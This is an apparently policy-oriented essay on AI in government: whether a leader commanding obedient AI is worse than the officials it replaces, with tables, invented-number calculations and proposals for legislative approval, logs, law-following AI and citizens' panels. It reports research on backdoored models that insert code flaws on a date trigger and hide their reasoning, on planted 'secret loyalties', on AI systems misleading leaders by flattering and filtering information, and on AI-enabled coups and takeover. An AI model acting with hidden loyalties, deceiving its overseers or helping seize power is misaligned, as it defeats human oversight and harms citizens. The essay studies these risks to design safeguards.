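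Anthropic's refusal had much the same effect as an official's open refusal. It forced the government to state its demand in public and defend it in court, and then the work went to someone else. The government needs only one willing supplier, and several were available. It can also avoid suppliers by running a model anyone can download. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped the government from using Llama on its employees' emails. If all the leading developers refused, the government might have to accept a weaker model, but one that sorts case files competently would be enough for many purposes.

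Hall quotes Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The complaint has some merit, because voters had elected the government and not Anthropic. It is weaker as a defence of the designation, because Lin's ruling distinguished declining a supplier's terms, which any customer may do, from using other powers to punish the supplier for them. Other companies will have noticed the punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues count attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards among the signs that American checks are already under strain.

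### A system that misleads its commander

The premise could also fail because the system follows every order and still ends up governing. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that power drifts towards whoever filters information and drafts decisions for a ruler. Niu, a researcher at Northern Arizona University, takes three examples from Chinese history:

1. **Punishing the truth.** At the Qin court in the third century BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. He then had the officials who had called it a deer prosecuted. Afterwards nobody dared tell the emperor anything the chancellor might dislike.
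2. **Controlling the queue.** Tang emperors wanted military orders to move faster, so they let palace eunuchs carry documents past the slow civil service. The eunuchs gained the power to decide which reports the emperor read first. A famine that he heard about after approving a campaign could not affect his decision.
3. **Writing the draft.** In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in order to govern alone. There was far too much paper for one man, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. The emperor kept the red brush that made a reply official, but usually approved what the secretaries had written.

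Niu sees a modern equivalent of each. Developers train models partly on human approval, which teaches the models to agree with the user. Search systems choose a few documents from thousands, and the user never sees the rest. A fluent draft is easier to sign than to check, since checking it properly means doing the work again.

The system Rozenshtein imagines has all three features. The president would approve a small sample of decisions, but the system might choose the sample and write the summaries, using what it has learned from his past reactions about what pleases him. He could feel completely in command while knowing little about what his government was doing.

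Niu's statistical evidence is much thinner than the history. It compares the quality of online public services in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 with whether a public database recorded any AI failure in each country the following year. An improvement of 0.1 in service quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure. The result is based on 80 observations and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. A second method met that standard but could use only six of the countries.

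The database relies largely on press reports, so Niu cannot tell whether capable governments hide their failures or have fewer of them. The comparison also does not measure who holds power, but it supports the narrower worry that a smoothly run digital administration may deal with its mistakes where outsiders cannot see them.

A leader who suspects a system is misleading him has remedies a Chinese emperor lacked. He can replace it within days, demand changes from the supplier, or give the same files to two different models and compare the answers. These remedies should work against crude errors. They help less when both models learned to please the same person, and they require a leader who wants to hear bad news.

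The drift that Niu describes would weaken a leader without giving citizens any of the power he lost. A claimant whose benefit stopped because of a bad draft is no better off if the president never knew about it. The drift would also make disobedience unpredictable. An official who refuses an unlawful order can explain why, whereas a system that shapes decisions by leaving things out may obstruct a lawful order as easily as an abusive one.

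### How far the US government has gone

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department IT official, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable". He wanted AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", according to Will. His conditions included a thorough risk analysis, a well-isolated network and continuous monitoring. He also wanted more regulation of AI companies. Rojas was speaking at a conference about his own field, and his remark is not a policy for the whole department, let alone a plan to let software decide farmers' claims.

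Officials from other agencies at the same event described more modest uses. The State Department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week on average, and new diplomats now learn which AI tools they may use and when. The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only particular models so that it can trust their output. The Library of Congress receives more proposals for AI experiments than it can support. Nothing they described resembles a model of the president's preferences that reviews every decision, and most of these tools help an employee who could still refuse an order.

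AI's role in writing federal rules may matter more, because a single rule can affect millions of people. A leader who controls the drafting needs far fewer obedient systems than one who wants to control every benefits office. Newhouse (2026) reported mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration pursues deregulation (*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*). American courts can strike down a rule if the agency cannot give adequate reasons for it, which gives agencies some incentive to keep people who understand what the software wrote. That incentive lasts only while someone can sue and the courts remain independent.

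Staff shortages like the one Rojas described can also remove people who might have refused an order, even if no one planned it. A later leader who wanted an obedient administration would then have far fewer of them to remove.

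## Whether a leader with obedient AI is worse than the delegation it replaced

The argument's fourth premise is that a leader who takes back control of an automated state inherits its systems without the officials who could refuse orders. No government quite fits that description yet. The US government still has nearly three million employees, and many of its AI tools only help them with their work. Even a fully automated department would keep some engineers, who could also refuse orders. But a leader can replace 20 engineers far more easily than 4,000 caseworkers, so the premise would mostly hold for a state that had automated that far.

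An earlier government's cuts might have removed the officials before the leader took back control. In that case, taking back control did not cause the loss. The fifth premise, that the result is worse than the delegation it replaced, therefore depends on what the leader replaced.

### Four things a leader might replace

1. A human civil service, in which permanent officials carry out ministers' policies and decide individual cases.
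2. An independent agency, run by people the leader cannot dismiss over a disagreement. The United States has fewer of these since the *Slaughter* ruling. The Federal Reserve may still be one.
3. AI under fixed rules with outside review. The leader cannot change the published rules alone, and courts or auditors can read the system's records.
4. AI that nobody effectively controls. Ministers sign what the systems draft, and no one understands the systems well enough to redirect them.

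The table compares each of these with a leader who commands obedient AI. Correction means fixing a wrong decision, and reversibility means taking power away from whoever holds it. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| | Responsiveness | Abuse by the leader | Detection | Correction of error | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human civil service | Slow and uneven | Harder if the order needs many people | Good: many people know, and some talk | Case by case, often slow | High: a new government gives new orders |
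| Independent agency | Low by design | Hard while members keep their posts | Fairly good: it publishes reasons | Slow, often through courts | Medium: the legislature must change the law |
| AI under fixed rules, with review | Medium: the legislature changes the rules | Hard while reviewers stay independent | Good, if reviewers use their access | Fast once someone finds the error | Fairly high |
| AI that nobody controls | Low or accidental | Hard, but harm can occur without an order | Poor | Poor | Low, and falling as people forget the work |
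| Leader with obedient AI | Very high to the leader, less certain to voters | Easy | Poor, unless outsiders hold the records | Very fast, if the leader wants it | High at first, low if he uses the system to stay in office |

A leader with obedient AI does worse than reviewed AI on almost everything except speed. He probably does better than AI that nobody controls, at least while voters can still remove him. The comparison with a human civil service is the closest, because he does better on responsiveness but worse on preventing and detecting abuse.

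Outside review also has a weakness that the table doesn't show. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents doing different legal jobs are likely to run on the same few underlying models, so their mistakes could be correlated. An auditor who checks a benefits system with a copy of the model that runs it may miss the same errors the system missed.

### The same order in two offices

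Suppose two offices each handle 100,000 housing-benefit claims. The first has 40 caseworkers, while the second has an AI agent and two engineers who maintain it. A minister obtains a list of 2,000 claimants who signed a petition against the government and orders both offices to stop paying them, which the law plainly forbids.

In the first office, the manager has to give each caseworker 50 names. Some caseworkers will stop the payments without asking why, but one may ask for the legal basis in writing. If each caseworker independently has a 5% chance of telling a journalist or a legislator, the chance that at least one does is about 87%.

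In the second office, the payments stop that afternoon, and 2,000 people receive well-written letters that give a plausible reason. If each of the two engineers is as likely to talk as a caseworker, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that courts may be too slow to stop this. A tenant could lose her home before she wins a remedy.

The human office's advantage shrinks if the minister is more careful. His staff might discover that most of the signers rent from small landlords who never supplied a reference, and he could order both offices to suspend every claim without a landlord's reference. The caseworkers would probably follow what looked like a routine instruction about paperwork. An outsider who could compare the suspended claims with the petition would then have the best chance of discovering the purpose, and she could do that as easily in the automated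 office, provided she could get the records.

Now suppose the order is lawful and popular. The minister promises every pensioner on the list of claimants an extra payment for a cold winter. The automated office pays it the same evening, while the human office needs new forms and finishes paying in March. The delay harms people too, although nobody would call it an abuse of power.

### Putting numbers on the comparison

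A simple calculation with invented numbers can weigh the two kinds of harm against each other. In each term there is a 10% chance that the leader gives a seriously abusive order, which does 100 units of harm if it succeeds. The order succeeds 30% of the time with human officials and 90% with obedient AI.

Expected harm per term is 0.10 × 0.30 × 100 = 3 with human officials and 0.10 × 0.90 × 100 = 9 with obedient AI. The leader with obedient AI is therefore worse, unless slow or unwilling officials do more than 6 units of harm per term by failing to carry out lawful policies that voters chose.

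| Assumption | Harm under the old delegation | Harm under the leader with obedient AI | Unresponsiveness must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials, as above | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Leaders give abusive orders less often (5%) when they expect refusal, and more often (20%) when they expect obedience | 1.5 | 18 | 16.5 |
| Abuse tends to outlast elections when AI carries it out | 3.75 | 45 | about 41 |
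| The old delegation was AI under outside review, with a 20% success rate | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| The old delegation was AI that would also have obeyed | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The third row assumes that a successful abuse has a 20% chance of surviving each later election with human officials and an 80% chance with obedient AI. It then lasts an average of 1.25 terms with human officials and 5 terms with obedient AI. This assumption changes the answer more than any other in the table, so most of the dispute is about whether voters could still undo the harm.

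The last row gives the opposite result. If the old system would have obeyed anyone who held the controls, a leader who takes it over adds no danger of this kind, and he is an improvement if he is even slightly more responsive. The increase from 3 to 9 happened several years earlier, when a previous government removed the people who might have refused, so a campaign against the new leader would target the wrong decision.

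The 10% is an average over all kinds of leader. Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk found democratic backsliding under 23% of populist leaders and 6% of others. Those rates could serve as a crude substitute for the 10%, though they measure damage to democracy rather than abusive orders, and the damage occurred despite whatever resistance officials offered. With those rates, obedient AI adds 13.8 to the expected harm under a populist and 3.6 under another leader. But a government that automates a department does not know which kind of leader will control it in ten years.

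### What responsiveness is worth

Obedient AI could plausibly deliver enough extra lawful change to offset the extra expected harm of 6. Suppose voters elect a leader to make ten lawful changes, each worth 2. Human officials deliver six of them before the term ends, and obedient AI delivers nine. The three extra changes are worth 6, which cancels the extra expected harm. Someone who thinks officials block more than this, or that leaders rarely give abusive orders, could reasonably prefer the leader with AI.

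Chief Justice John Roberts made the constitutional case for this kind of command in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). After independence, almost every American state had a weak governor who needed a council's consent to act. The framers of the federal constitution rejected that model. Alexander Hamilton argued that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each can blame the others. James Madison described a chain in which junior officials depend on senior ones, all of them on the president, and "the President on the community".

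Roberts also doubted that independent agencies are really independent. An official whom the president cannot dismiss may become more subservient to Congress, which controls her budget and can summon her to hearings. If that is right, the alternative to control by the president, whom voters can identify, is usually control by a committee chairman unknown to most of them, rather than by a neutral expert.

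Until now the chain has worked poorly. Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and "nothing will happen". An AI model of the president's preferences could change that. Rozenshtein rejects the democratic argument for such a model, but he grants that automated enforcement might treat identical cases the same way, which scattered officials often fail to do.

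AI would strengthen every link in Madison's chain except the last, between the president and the voters. A president could give a wetlands inspector new instructions every hour, but voters would still instruct the president only once every four years, with a single vote covering every issue.

Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, explains why a majority of voters may be better off when officials have some protection from an elected president, even if those officials are unaccountable and have no special expertise. American presidents are nearly always to the right or the left of the middle voter. Their positions may average out over the decades, but in any given year policy is some way from what most people want. Officials who respond slowly to each new president reduce these swings in policy.

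If the middle voter is at 0 on a scale from −10 to 10 and presidents alternate between the two ends, a president with full control always leaves policy 10 points from the middle. If an agency fixed at 8 has half the influence, policy is halfway between the agency and the president. That puts it at 9 under one president and −1 under the other, an average of 5 points from the middle. An agency with full control would leave policy at 8. Sharing power therefore keeps policy closer to the middle voter on average than giving either one full control, even though the agency is biased and elections don't affect it.

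This illustration is simpler than Stephenson's model, which also includes the effort a president must spend to influence an agency. He concludes that some insulation from presidential control is best except in special cases, though the best amount falls if the president is closer to the majority, if the agency is more biased, or if voters' wishes change quickly. The last condition matters for people who vote to take back control, since they usually want a large change soon. His argument supports officials who can slow a president down, but not officials who can stop him from governing.

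The same point reduces the value of obedience in the earlier example. Suppose most voters gain 2 from each of seven of the leader's ten changes and lose 2 from each of the other three. If human officials carry out 60% of each kind, voters gain 4.8 on balance. If obedient AI carries out 90%, they gain 7.2. The advantage of obedience is now only 2.4, well short of the 6 needed to offset the extra risk of abuse.

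### Whether voters could still remove the leader

The calculation depended most on how long an abuse lasts. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that obedient systems could let a leader stay in power indefinitely. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, clerks to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. All of them can withdraw their cooperation, as the strikers did in Berlin in 1920. If AI systems loyal to one person did this work, a general strike would lose most of its effect. The ruler could also replace the allies who had helped him take power, so he would no longer have to keep them satisfied.

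One of Forethought's scenarios closely resembles the argument tested here. A popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, and demands that they put his directives first and check only minimally for legality. The press objects and officials resign, but he replaces them with the systems, and the courts allow it. Without using soldiers, the president has gained a government that can watch opponents, enforce the law selectively against them and run an electoral commission, and he may never need to suspend the constitution.

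Kolt describes how resistance could become harder at that stage. AI agents that punished every small violation could end civil disobedience, in which people openly break an unjust law to argue that it should change. If people wanted to challenge a law in court, the agents might also penalise them before their case got there.

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and thinks there would be pressure to make them follow the law as well as the leader, especially in the army. It worries more about cases where the law and the leader conflict. A developer has to decide how much legal risk a system should accept, and whose reading of the law it should follow when the president and a court disagree. An elected leader has real authority, so a rule that favours his instructions can look reasonable until he misuses it. A war or a pandemic would also give him an excuse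 to deploy the systems before anyone had settled these questions.

There are good objections to the scenario. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, well beyond the systems available when Forethought published it in April 2025. A leader could not stage a coup with obedient software in a benefits office. He would need systems that did much of the work of the police, the army or the electoral authorities, and those institutions have reason to be cautious about adopting them. Some leaders would also take such power only if an easy opportunity arose. Forethought hopes so, which is partly why it recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it for a coup.

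How much a government uses AI is therefore a poor guide to how long an abuse would last. Ten thousand systems that schedule road repairs or answer questions about pensions do not affect the next election, but one system that decides who may register to vote could be enough to move the calculation from the first row to the third. The Venezuelan government's list of petition signers did lasting harm with very crude software because it affected people when they tried to use a check on the government.

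### When nobody is in command

The case for the leader looks stronger when the alternative is AI that nobody controls. Kulveit and colleagues observe that people influence large institutions both deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the institutions need their work. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no modern state has been without it.

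Oil-rich states suggest what happens when a government needs its people less. A government that lives on oil revenue can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so it has less reason to listen to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect in far more countries, as AI takes over the work of the police and the civil service.

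No one would have to plan this. Governments would adopt AI because rival states had done so, because it cost less than officials, and because it did not take bribes or build a following of its own. People might be pleased for a while, since crime and petty corruption could fall and services could improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Oversight boards would need more AI to check the answers. Claimants might get their money sooner than ever but have less influence over the rules than their grandparents had.

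Fixing one part of the problem can make another worse. For example, if people lose their jobs, the state can tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people who could once influence the state because it needed their taxes would then depend on it for their living. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent the whole process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

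This argument gives a voter a reason to want somebody in charge. Suppose the drift has a 40% chance of doing 30 units of harm in each term. Its expected harm is then 12 units, more than the 9 from a leader with obedient AI. People can also blame, persuade or vote against a leader, but not a process.

But a leader in command would not restore the influence people got from being needed by the state. He would need their work as little as the uncontrolled system did, and if he also controlled the election, he would not need their votes. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore counts against both arrangements. It favours the leader only while voting still works, the same condition that decided the case about coups.

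A leader with obedient AI may also command less than he appears to, like the Chinese emperors in Niu's account. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects presidents to have their own AI adviser, which would gather information from across the government and recommend what to do. He imagines John F. Kennedy consulting one during the Cuban missile crisis. Most current limits on federal AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president does not have to follow himself. DiNapoli thinks it is an open question whether the constitution requires a president to use independent judgement.

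Business leaders already seem willing to defer to AI. DiNapoli cites research by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would override a planned decision because of what AI told them, and 38% said they would trust it to make business decisions for them. They might act differently with a company at stake. Still, if a president accepted most of his AI adviser's recommendations, voters could blame him for decisions that no person had made.

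### Whether a bad ruler beats no ruler

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, compares two extreme outcomes, one in which a person uses AI to take over the world and one in which an AI system takes it over for itself. It questions the assumption that a bad leader would at least want recognisably human things, which might lead someone who fears uncontrolled AI to choose him instead.

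Davidson first compares typical people with typical AI systems, and expects the AI systems to behave better. People fall well short of their own moral standards, partly because evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness. Developers reward AI models for being honest and kind, and they can watch a model's behaviour, and even some of its reasoning, far more closely than anyone can watch a person.

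But neither a typical human nor a typical AI system would seize control of the world. If an AI did, its training must have failed badly. A person who did would probably be unusually ruthless and might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which seems less likely in a machine. Davidson thinks this selection effect worsens the outlook more for AI than for people, because an AI's values are harder to predict. He sees one reason for hope, which is that an AI might take power because developers had failed to make it accept limits, even though they had largely succeeded in giving it good aims.

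He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, though without much confidence. He doubts his case mainly because he expects developers to increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. Systems trained that way might waste the future on projects no human values.

Readers on the forum LessWrong took this doubt further when discussing *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One replied that trained systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers wanted, and that those goals need not make sense to humans. Another thought Davidson was right if good values are easy to train into AI and wrong if they are hard, and expected newer methods to make that training harder. The most serious reply was that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to kill everyone. Hardly any human wants that, and a terrible government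 may still fall as long as people are alive.

A defender of Davidson's view answered that history is a poor guide to how a human ruler with obedient AI would behave, because past tyrants needed some people and so treated them well. Hitler protected his inner circle while he murdered millions, and with machines doing all the work he might have spared far fewer. The first reader thought that rulers want something from other people, even if only their fear, and would not be content with AI substitutes. No one has ever ruled without needing other people, so neither reader had evidence.

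The reply about extinction seems stronger, since no later generation could correct it. But the point about Hitler applies to smaller cases too. The populist presidents on record all had to keep generals, party members and tax collectors on their side. Weyland's count of seven authoritarian outcomes among 40 populist governments may therefore understate the risk from a leader who commands obedient AI, even if he is no worse a person than they were.

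Most governments will have options besides a tyrant and a rogue machine. A minister who wants to reclaim a benefits system from a contractor can take command of it herself, or publish its rules and let outsiders inspect and stop it. In the invented figures, publishing the rules and allowing outside checks cuts the expected harm from 9 to 2, but she can't act as quickly. It also takes power away from her, so she has less reason than her voters to choose it.

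## Arrangements that decide who receives the returned power

Ministers have little reason to share control of a system they have just reclaimed, so anyone else who wants a share needs rules that guarantee it. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several arrangements, which differ widely in who would receive the power.

In a hypothetical country, an independent tax agency runs an AI agent that reads 4 million returns a year and picks 40,000 for audit. The agent follows written instructions, such as "look for income that doesn't match bank records." Small businesses complain that it picks them too often, and voters elect a government that promises to take back control of audits.

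The finance minister now controls the agent's instructions. On her first morning she can call off the audits of corner shops, as she promised. She can also tell the agent to look closely at organisations with foreign donors, which include most of the charities that criticise her, and to pass over an industry that funds her party. She can make these changes by editing a document, without having to look for a compliant tax commissioner as Nixon did.

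### A vote before the system runs

O'Keefe proposes that Congress list the government functions most open to abuse, such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, and ban AI in them by default until it passes a law approving the particular system. The executive would submit a plan describing the system, its test results, who could use it, and what changes the executive could make later without further approval. Congress could amend the plan, set an expiry date, and make the approval void if the executive broke a condition. Officials who deliberately ignored the ban, and suppliers who deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

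He compares this with the Senate's power to confirm department heads. Senators cannot vet every clerk, but if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

O'Keefe does not discuss tax audits, but his main example is a similar system, which pools data from many agencies to find possible crimes. A malicious government could aim it at its opponents while ignoring its allies. Under a scheme like his, the minister's staff could freely fix faults in the audit agent, but any new ground for choosing taxpayers would need a vote in the legislature, so the majority there would decide whom the agent looks for.

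If that majority votes as the minister tells it, she keeps the power. O'Keefe would approve testing in advance, so she could also run the agent on half the country and call it a pilot. He would probably exempt "narrow" AI too, because it is unlikely to displace many officials, but a simple statistical score could single out charities with foreign donors just as well. In the United States, the president could veto the statute, and Rozenshtein finds it hard to imagine enough votes to override him. Even if the statute passed, prosecutors who answer to the president would decide whether to charge anyone for breaking it.

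Congress also struggles to agree on technical questions. O'Keefe concedes this and would give it an AI research office, with separate majority and minority staff so that each party had experts it trusted. That might improve the debate without leading to a vote. In the audit example, though, deadlock would do limited damage because human inspectors could keep choosing audits while the ban lasted.

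### A record of every instruction

Under a simpler rule, no instruction would take effect until it appeared in a log that outsiders can read. Journalists, opposition politicians and the lawyers of audited charities would gain the power to expose what the minister has done, though not to veto it. She may drop the foreign-donor line rather than defend it.

Publishing audit rules immediately would also help people evade tax. The log could go to an auditor outside the government right away and become public when the audit year ends. The charities would then learn about the line months after the inspectors had visited, however.

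It matters who keeps the records of what an automated system does. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that digital systems do not necessarily produce the records needed for accountability, and that someone may be able to alter those records later. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a registry that the organisation running an agent does not control. It would tie each agent to a legally responsible person, check the agent's actions against the law in force at that moment, and allow the agent's authority to be withdrawn. They argue that an organisation's own controls can limit what an agent can access but cannot determine the authority under which it acts.

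In the audit example, the registry would name the minister as the person responsible for the foreign-donor line. Blycha and colleagues' open questions include how to govern the registry and how to test the whole design in practice. The registry would add little if the minister appointed the registrar.

The minister could also steer the agent without changing its instructions, by giving it a new database of organisations with foreign donors or having the model retrained. The log therefore has to cover data and model versions as well as instructions, which makes it longer and harder to read.

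### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes government work should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe and his co-authors contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its user. Earlier writers mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Current models can read statutes and judgments directly, so the proposal covers law in general, with priority for the constitution and the core of criminal law.

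The case for building refusal into an AI agent is that little else would restrain it. O'Keefe and his co-authors imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a disrespectful prisoner his medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but not an AI system that ran the prison and did the same, because the system is not a "person" under the American civil rights statute. He might also have no claim against the medical staff, who acted on a false note, or against the state, which may be immune. Few participants at a workshop on the idea disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters officials, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

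The government would have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. Congress could also declare void any official act by an agent that had not met this requirement. A charity that received an audit notice from such an agent could then refuse the audit.

American law forbids a president to request an audit of a particular taxpayer, so a law-following agent should refuse a list of names to audit. The line about foreign donors is a much harder case because it names nobody and a government may have honest reasons to examine foreign money. O'Keefe concedes that such systems cannot stop people from using loopholes, because loopholes are legal.

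Someone must also decide what the law is, and whoever does so gains much of the power the minister loses. *Law-Following AI* considers several candidates:

- **The agent itself.** It might reach a radically unorthodox reading of the law and act on it, which could threaten the stability of the legal order.
- **The courts, as the agent predicts them.** This ties the agent to a human authority, but many rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. The agent would also have to ignore improper ways to win, such as bribing a judge or counting on a pardon.
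- **The president.** Trump's order of February 2025, published in the Federal Register (2025), already binds employees to his reading of the law, and a government would hardly let its software hold legal views that its staff may not. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether a statute telling agents to refuse that reading would intrude on the president's authority.

Relying on courts concentrates power too. A single ruling by one trial judge could change how every AI agent in the government behaves, so O'Keefe et al. suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country might hear such disputes.

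Even when people agree on how to read the law, designers still have choices to make. Participants at the workshop asked whether an agent should follow a statute's text or its purpose, and how strictly. A perfectly strict audit agent would penalise every missing receipt. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that actions may be harmless when people take them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. An inspector who reads a restaurant owner's boastful newspaper interview is doing her job, but an agent that reads everything 4 million taxpayers have posted online could do harm, perhaps without breaking any law.

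A determined leader can change the law first, as Fidesz did in Hungary, and a law-following agent would then enforce the new law rigorously. The leader might also corrupt the test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger taught the models to hide their reasoning instead. In another experiment, auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data.

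The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every American institution now in a position to evaluate leading models is part of the executive branch, which has little incentive to check whether the models are loyal to it. The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a similarly protected body. The same reasoning applies to audits, so the finance ministry should not certify its own agent.

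### Automatic reports and obedience to courts

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send live updates to designated committees, report suspected abuses to Congress and comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. Nobody has built such a system for a whole department.

For tax audits, the most useful report would probably be a simple count. The agent picks 1% of returns, so out of 500 charities that have criticised the government it should pick about five. If it picked 60, the committee would know to ask why. The count would also expose favours, which the taxpayers who receive them don't complain about. If none of 500 companies that fund the minister's party faced an audit, the chance of that happening by luck would be under 1%. Charities and donors may differ from other taxpayers for legitimate reasons, so the figures would justify an inquiry but not prove abuse.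 They would still show the effect of the foreign-donor line, however innocently the minister had worded it.

Reports like these give power to opposition members of the committee if they can obtain the figures without the majority's consent. The minister would try to choose the categories herself, and would soon merge "charities" into "other organisations". She could also cite taxpayers' privacy, with some justification, since a committee that received individual returns might leak them, but giving it only counts would avoid most of that problem.

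Automatic obedience to courts would let a judge halt the charity audits within minutes. It would also remove the government's chance to appeal before complying, which governments sometimes need, so the statute would have to specify which orders take effect at once. The arrangement would limit the government only to the extent that the courts are independent. In Venezuela after 2004, it would have put the president's software under judges loyal to him.

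### Equal tools for everyone else

If AI strengthens the executive branch most, another response is to strengthen the other branches. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of developing AI for the courts and the legislature faster than for the executive. They also ask whether legal AI could help citizens defend their rights. Rozenshtein would restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on new technology, and give courts technical training and their own AI experts.

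A charity with a good AI legal assistant could draft its challenge in an afternoon instead of paying a lawyer for a week. Access to such assistants spreads power more widely than the other arrangements and lowers the cost of a challenge for an ordinary person. But most of the 40,000 audited taxpayers might then object, and the tax tribunal would need its own AI to read the objections.

The minister can defeat a legislature's AI assistant by withholding data, because the assistant, however capable, cannot compare audit rates it doesn't have. Suppliers are a second weakness. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that congressional offices largely use the same commercial models as everyone else, from companies that depend on the executive for contracts and export licences. Those companies may learn to anticipate what the executive wants without being asked. Rozenshtein also admits that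 legislators who understand AI well may still defer to the president.

### A human signature

Many laws require a person to approve what the software proposes. According to Biometric Update, New York's act of December 2024 has a demanding version of this rule, which requires reviewers to know the system's risks and limits, be trained in its use, and have the power to intervene.

Suppose four inspectors must sign all 40,000 audits a year. Each would have 10,000, which leaves under ten minutes per audit even if they do nothing else. The agent is usually right, its summary reads well, and an inspector who rejects a case has to explain why. After a few months, most would sign nearly everything. Rozenshtein calls this rubber-stamping. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly argues that people delegate more to military AI as it becomes faster and more reliable, even though policy still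 requires a human in the loop.

The inspectors also see only the returns the agent has picked, not the other 3.96 million, so they could not tell if the agent was sparing the minister's friends, however carefully they worked.

Schmitz and Bryson treat such gaps in responsibility as the result of design decisions, which institutions can make differently. They want institutions to have staff who can verify that a system works, and enough staff to preserve institutional knowledge. A tax agency could give inspectors a random sample of the returns its system did not select, and add cases with known errors to the queue to see which inspectors catch them.

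When a signature rule works, inspectors again choose whom to audit, roughly as they did before automation. The minister can take that choice away from them without changing the rule, by cutting the number of inspectors from forty to four or by appointing people who will sign whatever they are given.

### A citizens' panel with a veto

The research agenda of O'Keefe and colleagues has sections on the legislature, the courts and individual citizens, but it does not cover citizens acting together. A citizens' panel could fill that gap if it had the features of successful participation elsewhere, including binding authority and a secure place in law.

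For tax audits, the law might create a panel of 50 people, chosen by lot to serve for a year. The panel would have to approve any new ground for choosing taxpayers before it applied, and could suspend an existing ground for 90 days. Its members would see the instructions and the counts but no individual returns. They could not order audits, because members with a grudge against landlords could abuse that power just as a minister with a grudge against charities could.

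This is the only arrangement here that gives ordinary people even a narrow part of the decision itself. It is also rather easy to weaken. The minister could send the panel 300 technical changes in a month, with the foreign-donor line at number 214. She could also choose the experts who advise it, or move charity audits to a system the law does not mention. A cap on proposals would help, much like Peterson's limits on how many versions a leader's staff may try. So would a definition that covers any software used to select taxpayers, whatever its name. A government with a loyal majority can still abolish the panel, but it has to do so in public.

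### What governments have put into law

Governments have started to limit their own use of AI, mostly through disclosure and human review. WashU Law's *Government Use of AI* sorts the American states' approaches into task forces, risk management, transparency rules and purchasing rules, and does not list a legislative vote on each system.

New York has gone further than most, with a 2024 act that requires agencies to review their AI software, send the reviews to the governor and legislative leaders, and post them online (Insurance Journal, 2024). The act also bars automated decisions on unemployment benefits or child care assistance unless a person consistently monitors the system. A tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists two more New York laws, one from February 2025 on maintaining an inventory of AI and another on AI in certain state and local bodies, as well as a Texas law of June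 2025 on how government bodies use AI and manage data.

Other proposals have stalled or are pending. A California bill would stop state agencies from using an automated result as the sole basis for an adverse decision about services, according to the California Senate's *State agencies* (2026). A committee held the bill back on 14 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026). In Australia, Kate Chaney's bill would generally prevent federal bodies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to OPAX. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), said its gaps leave people without redress, and urged immediate action.

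Executives can also expand their use of AI without waiting for a statute. Virginia's then governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed an AI bill and signed an order for a pilot in which AI agents look for state regulations to trim, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?*

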